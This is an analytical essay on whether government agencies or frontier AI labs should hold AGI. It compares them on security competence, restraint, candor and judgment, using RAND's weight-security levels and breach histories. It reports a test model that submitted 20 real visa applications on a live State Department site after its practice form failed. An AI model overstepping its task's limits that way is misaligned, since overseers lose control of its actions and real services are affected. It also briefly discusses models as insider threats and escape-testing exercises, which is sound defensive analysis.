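# Security competence, restraint, candor and judgment: comparing government agencies and AI labs as custodians of AGI

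## What does a custodian of AGI do, and who might be one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments increasingly treat their work as a matter of national security. The custodian of an AGI system is the organization that holds it and decides who may use, change and inspect it.

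The United States has two plausible kinds of custodian. One is the frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The other is the agency, a government body with national security duties. Examples are the CIA, the FBI, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks. Both have overseers, meaning bodies entitled to check on them, such as a legislature, a court or a board of directors.

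Physically, the custodian guards a set of files containing the model weights, the many numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, though running it still takes many specialized chips. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, contrasts AI with uranium: a state can fence a reactor, guard an enrichment plant and inspect both. Someone can copy the weights over a network without removing the original, so the custodian may not notice the loss.

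### What the custodian decides

A custodian's first job is to control access, because every use of the system depends on it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company withheld it from the general public but gave it to selected technology companies and to organizations responsible for critical software. Access can also come with conditions. Anthropic supplied its models to the government on condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* interprets this dispute as being about who draws the line between lawful, safe and strategically necessary use.

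Deployment is the decision of whether and when to put a model into wide use. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for June 26, 2026. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. OpenAI held the broad launch until the administration approved it in July.

Security covers protection against thieves, disloyal insiders and unauthorized actions by the system itself. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case of unauthorized action by a model. Anthropic had asked a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them.

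A custodian then has to decide what to disclose, to whom and how soon. Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on October 8 and published an account the next day that left out the names of the affected systems. The White House responded by declaring that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The White House statement named no penalty for a company that fails to report, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

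The last decision is when to stop, which can mean halting a training run, withdrawing a model or not building the next one. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable 5, its public version, and Fable went off the market for a time. Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was limited and the restriction unjustified. Anthropic owned the model and held the weights, but a government department decided when to stop. Different parties can make the decisions that custody involves, and who makes them can change without any change in who owns the company.

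### From private lab to national project

A private lab could keep the weights, write its own rules and choose what to show the government. At the other extreme, the government could gather the leading researchers, chips and weights into a single program under its command, like the Manhattan Project. Most practical arrangements lie between the two. Movement through this middle range is usually called soft nationalization, in which the state gains control through many separate measures but leaves the companies in private hands.

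| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light supervision | Lab | Lab | Voluntary safety pledges |
| Visibility | Lab | Lab, after showing the model to officials | 30-day access under the June 2026 executive order |
| Conditional permission | Lab | Lab, with government approval | GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Lab, with copies in classified facilities | Government, for its own versions | Defense contractors |
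| National project | Government | Government | Manhattan Project |

The US government still supports light supervision of AI companies. In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check on them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

Visibility means the government learns what the labs are doing. It can require reports on large training runs, test models itself, or station its own people on site, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. President Biden's 2023 order on AI provided some visibility by requiring developers to hand over safety-test results. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. President Trump's Executive Order 14409,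 of June 2, 2026, relies on the labs' consent instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, labs may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the director of the NSA determines which models count.

Under conditional permission, the lab needs approval. The tools include licenses for training runs, approval of major customers and limits on computing power. The June order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement, and Just Security argued that a president could not lawfully impose one without statutory authority. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department got much the same result with export controls. The Center for American Progress and, from the other side of politics, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call the outcome a de facto licensing system.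 The rules remain hard to judge because the administration's framework for frontier models, reportedly finished in August, was still unpublished in mid-October, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*.

Operational integration usually begins with contracts. The lab builds versions of its models for classified work, its staff obtain security clearances, and the government gets priority in a crisis. Anthropic, for example, has already embedded engineers at the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. The Cairo Review predicts that the labs will end up much like defense contractors, privately owned and deeply dependent on the state.

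Ownership can also change by degrees. A government can buy a minority stake or a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. It can also appoint directors or buy the company outright. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and sold it within a few years. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, and officials have held early talks with some of them about shares or profit-sharing. Depending on its voting rights, such a stake may bring in money but give the government little say over the weights.

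According to the Cairo Review, the United States is unlikely to go as far as a national project without a severe shock. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that nobody could resolve quickly, and the labs are entangled with cloud providers, energy suppliers and millions of customers. These are good reasons against a takeover for a government that sees AI as a large and valuable industry, but they would matter much less to one that had come to believe AGI would decide the balance of world power. Governments that thought the balance of power was at stake have found ways around legal obstacles before. The Cairo Review lists events that could change a government's mind: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the labs' models, or a Chinese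 breakthrough.

Formal ownership can be a poor guide to how closely a government and its AI labs are tied, as China shows. Beijing can already steer its labs through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. Seizure might also drive away the engineers who make the labs valuable. But the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, while American intelligence and defense agencies use American models daily.

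### Who watches each candidate

The agencies answer to the President, who commands them and can dismiss their heads. The House and Senate intelligence committees have a legal right to be kept informed of intelligence activities, and they help set the budgets. Inspectors general investigate waste and abuse from inside each agency and report to both its head and Congress. A president can remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen in one night, including the Defense Department's. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of eleven federal judges, rules in secret on requests for certain kinds of surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. The court would not review a decision to release an AGI system or shut one down unless surveillance were involved.

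The labs have more overseers, in a less orderly arrangement. Boards of directors can fire a chief executive, and investors can withhold money. Securities regulators matter more as the labs go public, because a listed company is liable for misleading its shareholders about serious risks. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. Courts hear suits against the labs and suits the labs bring against the government. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models if they sell in Europe, wherever they are based. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional investigation from January and tells companies to assess their exposure to newly elected state attorneys general.

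Labs also let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test their models, largely by invitation. The American government's own evaluator is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes it as weak, saying that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent director, and no longer publishes research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the evaluator's staff to report to it informally.

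The security agencies now also oversee the labs. The NSA's director decides which models fall under the June order, and the White House has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing how labs will report incidents. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to this reliance on intelligence and cyber-defense bodies and would have the Commerce Department's center lead evaluations instead. The NSA also reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which makes it a customer of a company whose products it helps regulate. Any comparison of the two candidates has to allow for this oversight, because when a lab holds back a model in late 2026, the caution may be its own or the government's.

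### The argument over nationalization in 2026

By June 2026 Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, was warning other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI labs (Fortune, 2026). Different published arguments emphasize different qualities in a custodian: competence at security, restraint toward the public at home, candor with overseers, and judgment of unfamiliar risks.

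In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. His case rests mostly on candor and judgment. He recalls that OpenAI's board once fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid", and finds it damning that researchers keep building a technology they think might kill everyone. If true, this counts against the labs, but it does not establish that the agencies are more truthful or more prudent. Ackerman himself is uneasy about how deeply AI is becoming embedded in the security state.

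In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every form of government ownership, including equity stakes. Part of his argument concerns restraint, since state control of information technology has endangered speech and freedom in the past. Much of the rest concerns innovation and competition, which matter a great deal to an economy but are a separate issue from whether a custodian is safe. Khanna makes a related argument but concedes that nationalized labs might well produce safer AI, though more slowly and with weaker capabilities, because bureaucracies favor caution and accountability. Khanna would keep the state as referee, a role that proposals for shared custody develop further.

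Security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the US government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Their research would go to public institutions modeled on the national laboratories, and their data centers would run like water or electricity utilities. Schneier and Sanders say that democratic oversight would make the models more open, direct them toward public needs, and end the pursuit of AGI, which they regard as fanciful and anti-social. Their case again rests on candor and judgment, and it assumes that Congress would supervise the new agencies more closely than investors now supervise the labs. They do not consider whether a public agency would protect the model weights from theft any better than the labs do.

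## Why treat these as four qualities rather than one?

Much of the 2026 argument over nationalization compared different kinds of failings. Ackerman condemned the labs as dishonest and reckless, while Thierer warned of what governments do with control over information. Both may be right, so asking who is more trustworthy is of little use without specifying what they would be trusted to do.

In a doctoral thesis on trust in business, Clark (2024) gives a general reason to separate these qualities. People are vulnerable to one another in different ways, and different vulnerabilities call for different features in the person or organization being trusted. Clark uses "trustworthiness" for the features that reduce those vulnerabilities. The public is vulnerable to a custodian of AGI in at least four ways, because the custodian may lose the system, abuse it, hide what is happening or misjudge the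 danger.

### Four failures and how to test for them

Security competence is the ability to protect the system and its secrets from thieves and insiders, and to prevent the system itself from taking unauthorized actions. A clean record is weak evidence of it, since a theft can go unnoticed. A staged attack is more informative. Skilled attackers, some with an ordinary employee's access, try to steal a dummy file while a referee records how far they get and how long the defenders take to react. A similar exercise can give a model the chance to leave its test environment.

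Restraint means not using the system against the people of one's own country, even when able to. It prevents abuses such as spying on political opponents or manipulating voters. A lab that has never had access to phone records has not shown restraint by leaving them alone. Evidence about a custodian's restraint comes from cases where it had the means and a motive for abuse and expected little punishment.

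Candor is telling overseers what they need to know, accurately, promptly and without being forced. When it fails, overseers approve things they would have stopped. An investigator can test it by comparing what leaks, lawsuits or declassified files revealed about an incident with what the custodian told its overseers at the time. It also matters when the custodian disclosed the incident and whether anyone else had already found out. A custodian can be candid without publicity, for example by telling a closed committee everything.

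Judgment is estimating unfamiliar risks well and acting sensibly on the estimate. It guards against releasing a dangerous system and also against withholding a useful one for no good reason. Results alone are a poor guide to judgment, because a reckless decision can turn out well. A fairer test is to score forecasts the custodian wrote down in advance and check whether its decisions followed from them. Nobody can score a forecast about a catastrophe that has not happened, but a custodian also makes smaller predictions that can be scored, such as when a model will first be able to do something dangerous.

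Four imaginary custodians show that none of these qualities guarantees another:

- A conscientious lab correctly predicts that a foreign intelligence service will come for its weights. It warns its regulator, spends what it can on defense and loses the weights anyway. It lacks only security competence.
- An agency guards its system perfectly and understands the risks. It tells the legislature openly that it is using the system to track protesters, and the governing party approves. It lacks only restraint.
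- Another agency guards its secrets well, leaves citizens alone and assesses risks soundly, but it lies to its legislature about a failed safety test to avoid interference. It lacks only candor.
- A secure, decent and truthful lab assures its regulator in good faith that a model is harmless, and is wrong. It lacks only judgment.

Each custodian lacks a different one of the four qualities and has the other three, so together they show each quality occurring without each of the others. For example, the lab that lost its weights is candid but not competent at security, while the lying agency is competent at security but not candid.

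Published comparisons of possible AGI projects also suggest that a project can be strong on one of these qualities and weak on another. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks a national project best of three options on security and worst on the danger of misuse. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares an international project with regulated private companies and similarly finds that more government involvement could improve information security, but that centralization could lead to abuse of power.

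### What theories of trust contribute

The best-known academic account of trustworthiness, from management research, is *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. The paper argues that three perceived characteristics explain most of what makes a party seem trustworthy. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A footnote points out that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar trio of intelligence, goodwill and character.

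Their main example is an employee choosing a mentor. A mentor with high integrity may not know enough about the company to help. An honest and brilliant mentor may have no attachment to the employee, who would then hesitate to admit mistakes because the mentor might use the information for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who lacks ability could damage the employee's career by telling the wrong people about those mistakes.

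In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill lists three standards with institutions in mind. They are honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability, which means being honest and competent consistently. She calls these standards indispensable but says others matter too.

| Quality | Mayer and colleagues | O'Neill and Bardrick | Where the fit is loose |
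|---|---|---|---|
| Security competence | Ability | Competence | Discreetness, or keeping secrets, falls under integrity in the 1995 model |
| Restraint | Benevolence, integrity | Honesty, if the custodian has promised restraint | A custodian can mean well and still spy on people |
| Candor | Integrity, benevolence | Honesty | Truthful answers can leave out what nobody asked about |
| Judgment | Ability | Competence | Acting on an estimate also depends on motives |

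Restraint fits the 1995 model worst. Benevolence in that model is an attachment to a particular person, and no agency or company has that kind of relationship with a whole population. A benevolent custodian might even watch everyone for their own protection. Integrity comes closer to restraint, but it depends on whose principles count. An official who sincerely puts national security above privacy has integrity to people who share that ranking. Mayer and colleagues similarly argue that a company committed only to profit lacks integrity unless the person judging it accepts profit as a sufficient principle.

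They also observe that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls would punish deceit. A custodian that leaves citizens alone only because a court would catch it has not shown restraint. The public is just as safe while the court works, but that safety comes from the court and would end if the custodian found a way around the court's supervision.

The 1995 model groups judgment with ability, which it treats as specific to a domain. A record of good decisions about spy satellites or search engines may therefore not carry over to AGI, and no organization yet has a record of holding AGI. The definition of judgment also includes acting sensibly. The researchers whom Ackerman faults for building what they fear may estimate the risk very well, and the fault may lie instead in what they want or in what their rivals are doing.

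Both theories also need care when applied to organizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust describes trust between persons as arguably the dominant paradigm, and the 1995 model concerns one individual's trust in another. A custodian's scores are averages over many people, since a lab may have excellent security engineers and evasive lawyers. The scores can also go out of date quickly, for example when an agency gets a new head.

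### What "separate" means

The claim that a custodian's qualities are separate can mean that they are distinct concepts, that overseers can measure them separately, or that they are statistically independent, so that a score on one gives no information about the others. Height and weight, for example, are distinct concepts measured with different instruments, but they are not independent, because taller people tend to weigh more.

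The imaginary custodians show only that the four qualities are conceptually distinct. Whether overseers can measure them separately depends on the available evidence. A staged attack tests security without relying much on the custodian's word, but the custodian itself usually holds the evidence about domestic use or internal risk estimates.

The four qualities are almost certainly not statistically independent, because some causes affect several of them at once. One is leadership. Mayer and colleagues mention the boss who always "shoots the messenger", whose staff learn not to deliver bad news. At a lab or an agency, such a boss would hear late about break-ins, pass incomplete information to overseers and base risk estimates on flattering reports. Incentives also affect several qualities. A lab racing a competitor has reason to spend less on security, shorten its tests and keep embarrassing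 results from regulators. An agency that expects blame for any attack it misses has reason to collect more data on the public and exaggerate threats. Secrecy can improve security while reducing candor, since it hinders both spies and overseers.

Four distinct qualities can still fail together, which affects both how likely a failure is and how much damage it does. Suppose each quality has a 10 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. If all four always fail together, the chance is only 10 percent, but no quality remains to limit the damage. A custodian with poor security but intact candor, by contrast, can at least warn others.

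Dependence among the four qualities also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If an agency runs an illegal surveillance program and lies about it to Congress, the program counts against its restraint and the lie against its candor. Both marks are fair, but if both result from one decision by one director, they are weaker evidence about the agency's general character than two unrelated scandals would be.

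### The halo effect

Even if the qualities varied independently in custodians, people's ratings of them might not. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike found raters "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities". They seemed to form a general opinion of a person and let it influence every specific score. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

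*Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of Thorndike's figures from one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets on several traits. The ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence may well help a cadet lead, but it is much harder to see why it should be so closely related to physique.

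A more recent paper, *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* (Lee, Alarcon and Capiola, 2022), found the same pattern in judgments of trustworthiness. It analyzed 484 American workers' responses to 28 statements about their supervisors, taken from two standard questionnaires, one of them built on the 1995 model. The best-fitting statistical model had one general factor, in effect an overall impression of the supervisor, and smaller factors for ability, benevolence and integrity. The paper calls this result "essentially unidimensional". The smaller factors still helped to explain several workplace outcomes, so the workers were picking up some real differences between the qualities.

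These findings concern impressions of individual people, and correlated ratings do not prove that the raters were biased, because a supervisor who is good at one thing may really be good at others. The review *Nature and consequences of halo error* reports that researchers have not been able to separate this true halo from the illusory kind, and it recommends that applied studies stop using measures of halo as an outcome for now.

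In the debate over AGI, the two kinds of halo are just as hard to tell apart. Someone impressed by the NSA's codebreakers may assume that the agency would also make wise decisions about releasing a model. A lab that publishes frank accounts of its mistakes may get credit for security it does not have. One precaution is to compare all the custodians on one quality before moving to the next, using evidence specific to that quality. This reduces the influence of a general impression, though the evaluator still has one.

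### Why candor has a special place

Overseers learn much of what they know about a custodian from the custodian itself. For example, the public account of the 20 visa applications came from Anthropic. As a result, the more honest organization can look worse.

Suppose a lab has 10 serious incidents in a year and reports nine of them, while an agency has 40 and reports four. Anyone who counts only reports will think the lab is more than twice as accident-prone. Overseers cannot estimate the number of incidents from the number of reports without some idea of what share the custodian discloses.

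Outsiders can estimate what share of its incidents an agency discloses if some incidents come to light independently. If leaks and lawsuits reveal 10 incidents, and the agency had reported only one of them, it appears to disclose about a tenth of its incidents. If it reported four in all, the estimated total is about 40. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The method assumes that the incidents revealed independently are a fair sample. If the agency conceals its worst incidents and leakers reveal mainly those, the estimated total will be too high.

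The method does not work where nothing leaks. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, O'Neill jokes that she does not think she has many friends who are competent and reliable but extremely dishonest, and that if she does, she has not spotted it yet. A custodian of that kind would have an excellent record on all four qualities until somebody opened its files. Bernie Madoff, whom O'Neill and Bardrick mention, defrauded investors of billions of dollars for almost two decades.

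Publishing more documents only partly solves the problem. O'Neill and Bardrick distinguish transparency, which only makes material public, from communication that the audience can understand and assess. A custodian could give a congressional committee 10,000 pages of test logs and still leave its members uninformed. The test of candor should therefore include whether overseers understood the important facts in time to act on them.

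Candor matters less for measurement when overseers can read a system's logs or stage an attack themselves, because they don't have to take the custodian's word for the results. Even a perfectly honest custodian can report only what it knows. If its security is too weak to detect a theft, it will sincerely tell overseers that none has occurred.

### Is there a fifth quality?

It makes more sense to ask how durable each of the four qualities is than to score durability separately. O'Neill's definition of reliability as consistency in honesty and competence suggests this approach. Durability matters because AGI may need guarding for decades, and a custodian with high scores today might have low ones in five years. Companies go bankrupt or change owners, and agencies change direction after elections. But durability is good only in a good custodian, since a deceitful one does more harm the longer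 it lasts.

Technical skill at alignment, meaning the ability to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, has a stronger case for being a fifth quality. A custodian might keep out every spy, respect the public, tell the truth and assess the risks correctly, and still be unable to make its system behave as intended. Leaving this skill out could also be unfair to the labs, which employ many of the people who have it. But two of the four qualities already cover much of the danger. Security competence includes preventing unauthorized actions by the system itself, and good judgment includes not deploying a system that nobody can control. The skill is also easier to transfer than an institution's habits, because a government could hire the researchers or contract with their employer. Alignment can reasonably stay within security competence, as long as nobody assumes that an organization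 good at catching spies is also good at controlling models.

The best candidate for a fifth quality is legitimacy. Belfield defines a legitimate project as one whose process people widely accept as fair, appropriate or right and which distributes the benefits of advanced AI broadly. On this view, the changes from advanced AI may be so profound that they require democratic consent. A company founder could hold AGI securely, never use it against anyone, answer every question from regulators truthfully and forecast risks superbly. That founder would have all four qualities but would still be making decisions for millions of people who never agreed to it, and might keep most of the gains. Belfield ranks a private project below a national one on legitimacy, so leaving it out of the comparison favors the labs.

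The main argument against including legitimacy among the qualities is that it depends largely on the arrangement under which a custodian holds power. If Congress passed a law authorizing a lab to hold AGI under public supervision, the lab's legitimacy would rise at once, but its security, restraint, candor and judgment would not change. Legitimacy is also hard to measure by public acceptance. People may accept a custodian that has deceived them, so poor candor could produce a high score. Legitimacy therefore fits better into the choice between forms of custody than into a comparison of past conduct. It could still be decisive in that choice, since two custodians with identical records might have very different claims to hold the system.

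## Who is better at keeping AGI from being stolen or getting loose?

Belfield and Forethought both expect more government involvement to make an AGI project more secure. This is natural, because intelligence agencies have guarded secrets from hostile states for decades and AI companies have only recently had to. But it applies mostly to theft. Security also includes preventing the AGI itself from taking unauthorized actions, and experience with spies may not help much with that.

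### What a custodian has to protect

The most valuable single item is the file of model weights. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Their size helps the defender, who can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At one megabyte per second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to transfer. Thiergart (2025) explains in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that a thief who gets the whole file can remove the model's safety training.

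Research secrets are the methods that make one lab's models better than another's. They are found in code, documents, messages and people's heads, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Limits on data transfer won't prevent their loss, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give a secret away. The harm takes longer to arrive, though, because a rival that learns the secret still has to train its own model.

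A custodian also has to protect the running system. An intruder with a stolen password can use a model without copying it, and a saboteur might alter it so that it quietly performs badly.

The possible thieves include criminals, employees and foreign intelligence services. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on defending labs against the strongest states, also wants custodians to treat the AI system itself as a new type of insider threat. It works inside the data center, may have aims its developers did not intend, and can act with a degree of autonomy that security staff have not dealt with before.

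### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of lab security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a research organization with long ties to US national security work. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier labs. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should usually stop, and lists the measures each level would need.

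| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of required measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on data leaving, vetting of investors, four layers |
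| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, protection equivalent to Top Secret, eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures below it. Levels 4 and 5 differ in how high a priority the target is for the attacking state. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5. AGI would surely be among the targets of that handful, so its custodian needs to meet level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 could not yet be reached and expected that labs would need help from the national security community to reach it.

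The scale is least certain at the top. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels, but their opinions on defending against an attack by the strongest states ranged from believing level 3 measures would be enough to believing no system could seriously hinder it.

### Where the labs stand

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, that a few might have started on level 4, and that some were much further behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a lab-by-lab assessment, reaches similar conclusions. It guesses that OpenAI was slightly above level 2 and accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented level 2. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, claimed that a motivated thief without state backing could not steal its critical model information, which the assessment rejects as very implausible.

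By 2026 the estimates were somewhat higher. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly level 3. On December 4 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, gives the rating as below level 3. The difference matters because a lab below level 3 might fail to stop criminals and insiders. On either version, a capable state that made a serious effort could probably take the weights.

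These ratings come from unpublished reviews and informed guesses, and none of the raters had to explain how they reached them. But the ratings agree with one another, and Anthropic's own policy is consistent with them. An earlier version of its security standard, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, explicitly excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". The company reasoned that its models at the time would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. The third version of the policy requires protection against insiders and recommends RAND's level 4 to the industry, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

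The labs thus gained at most about one level in a year and a half, and RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply toward the top of the scale.

### The case for the agencies

The agencies do not publish ratings of this kind, so the argument for them rests on the protections they have. The government keeps its most sensitive files on networks physically separate from the internet. A remote hacker has to find a way in through something like a disloyal employee, a tampered device or one of a few guarded gateways.

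Access to these networks requires a security clearance. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and intelligence agencies usually add a polygraph test, which US law bars most private employers from using. Officials also divide secrets into compartments, so even a cleared employee should see only what the job requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this the central principle for protecting research secrets.

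The agencies can also pursue the thief. The NSA may learn of an operation by listening to the people planning it. The FBI can watch a suspect, search a home with a warrant and make arrests. A lab that suspects an employee of spying can investigate its own systems, dismiss the employee, sue or call the FBI.

RAND's fifth level draws on government practice in requiring protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information. But its other requirements include formal checks of key hardware and tight limits on who may supply software, so an agency with a Top Secret network does not automatically meet level 5.

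An agency also couldn't simply apply its usual rules to AGI. Thiergart thinks that clearances take too long for the AI industry, that strict compartments would slow research too much and that few engineers would agree to live beside a data center in the desert. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. An agency that took over a lab would have to relax its rules or lose many of the lab's staff. Agencies' security is strong today partly because their current work can be done under such rules.

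The government's security advantage also comes from having fewer users. A system that serves 200 analysts in one building is much easier to defend than one that serves millions of customers, so a lab that gave up its customers would become more secure too. Thiergart lists as an open question whether a model could keep answering requests at all under level 5 security.

### What the agencies have lost

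Some of the agencies' known breaches are far better evidence than others of how well they would guard AGI. An agency would keep AGI on a classified network, so a theft from such a network is far more relevant than a break-in at a recruitment website.

| Case | Loss | Was the system classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | NSA documents about surveillance | Yes |
| Personnel records, 2015 | Files on about 21.5 million people | No |
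| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | NSA hacking tools | The tools were; nobody has publicly established where the thieves got them |
| Vault 7, 2017 | CIA hacking tools | Yes |
| FBI jobs site, September 2026 | Data on thousands of employees | No |
| FBI crime database, November 2026 | Extent unclear | Almost certainly not, since police nationwide use it |

Snowden was a contractor with a valid clearance and a system administrator's access. Separating the network from the internet did not stop him, because he was already inside it. The same was true of Joshua Schulte, the CIA programmer convicted of giving the Vault 7 files to WikiLeaks.

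The theft of the CIA's hacking tools is the closest precedent for stolen weights, because anyone who copied the tools had the capability. The CIA's internal review found that employees had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls to stop them from copying files to portable drives. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had passed the files quietly to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known, according to the review.

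The Shadow Brokers, a group whose members remain unidentified, posted the NSA's hacking tools online, and other attackers soon built one of them into two destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and NotPetya caused damage that RAND puts at more than $10 billion. RAND cites the NSA and CIA losses as evidence that even organizations that invest heavily in security suffer severe breaches.

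On RAND's scale, Snowden and Schulte were level 3 threats, so the networks they stole from did not meet level 3, at least at the time. The agencies tightened their controls afterward, but in 2023 the government discovered that a junior member of the Air National Guard had been posting classified documents in an online chat group. Isolation from the internet has also failed at least once, in 2008, when an infected flash drive carried a foreign intelligence service's software onto the US military's classified networks.

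The Manhattan Project is an older precedent for protecting research secrets. Knowledge was much harder to guard than material, even for a wartime military program in a remote desert town. The project kept control of its plutonium, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist authorized to work at Los Alamos, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

The other cases concern unclassified systems. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had broken into its human resources department, the Office of Personnel Management. They took the results of background investigations into people who had applied for security clearances. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's jobs site and claimed to have data on almost all FBI agents, which may be an exaggeration. *FBI Blames Contractor’s Missed Patch for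 ShinyHunters Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a contractor from the consulting firm Accenture had failed to install a software update. Regular updating belongs to level 1 on RAND's scale.

The November case involved the database that police across the country use to look up wanted or missing people and stolen property. President Trump acknowledged the intrusion and suggested it might expose investigations he had criticized, according to *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

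The breach of a jobs site is weak evidence about the security of the NSA's classified networks, which have different equipment, staff and rules. But the stolen data can help someone attack those networks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance*, found that the data identified analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. Sherman (2026), in *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster*, compares the breach to handing a foreign adversary a gold mine. A spy service looking for an insider to bribe or threaten would want such a list, and could use the background files stolen in 2015 to find out who was in debt.

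### What the labs have lost

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral, and both leaked after their developers had shared copies outside the company. The leaks are therefore weak evidence about how well OpenAI or Anthropic protects weights that it doesn't share.

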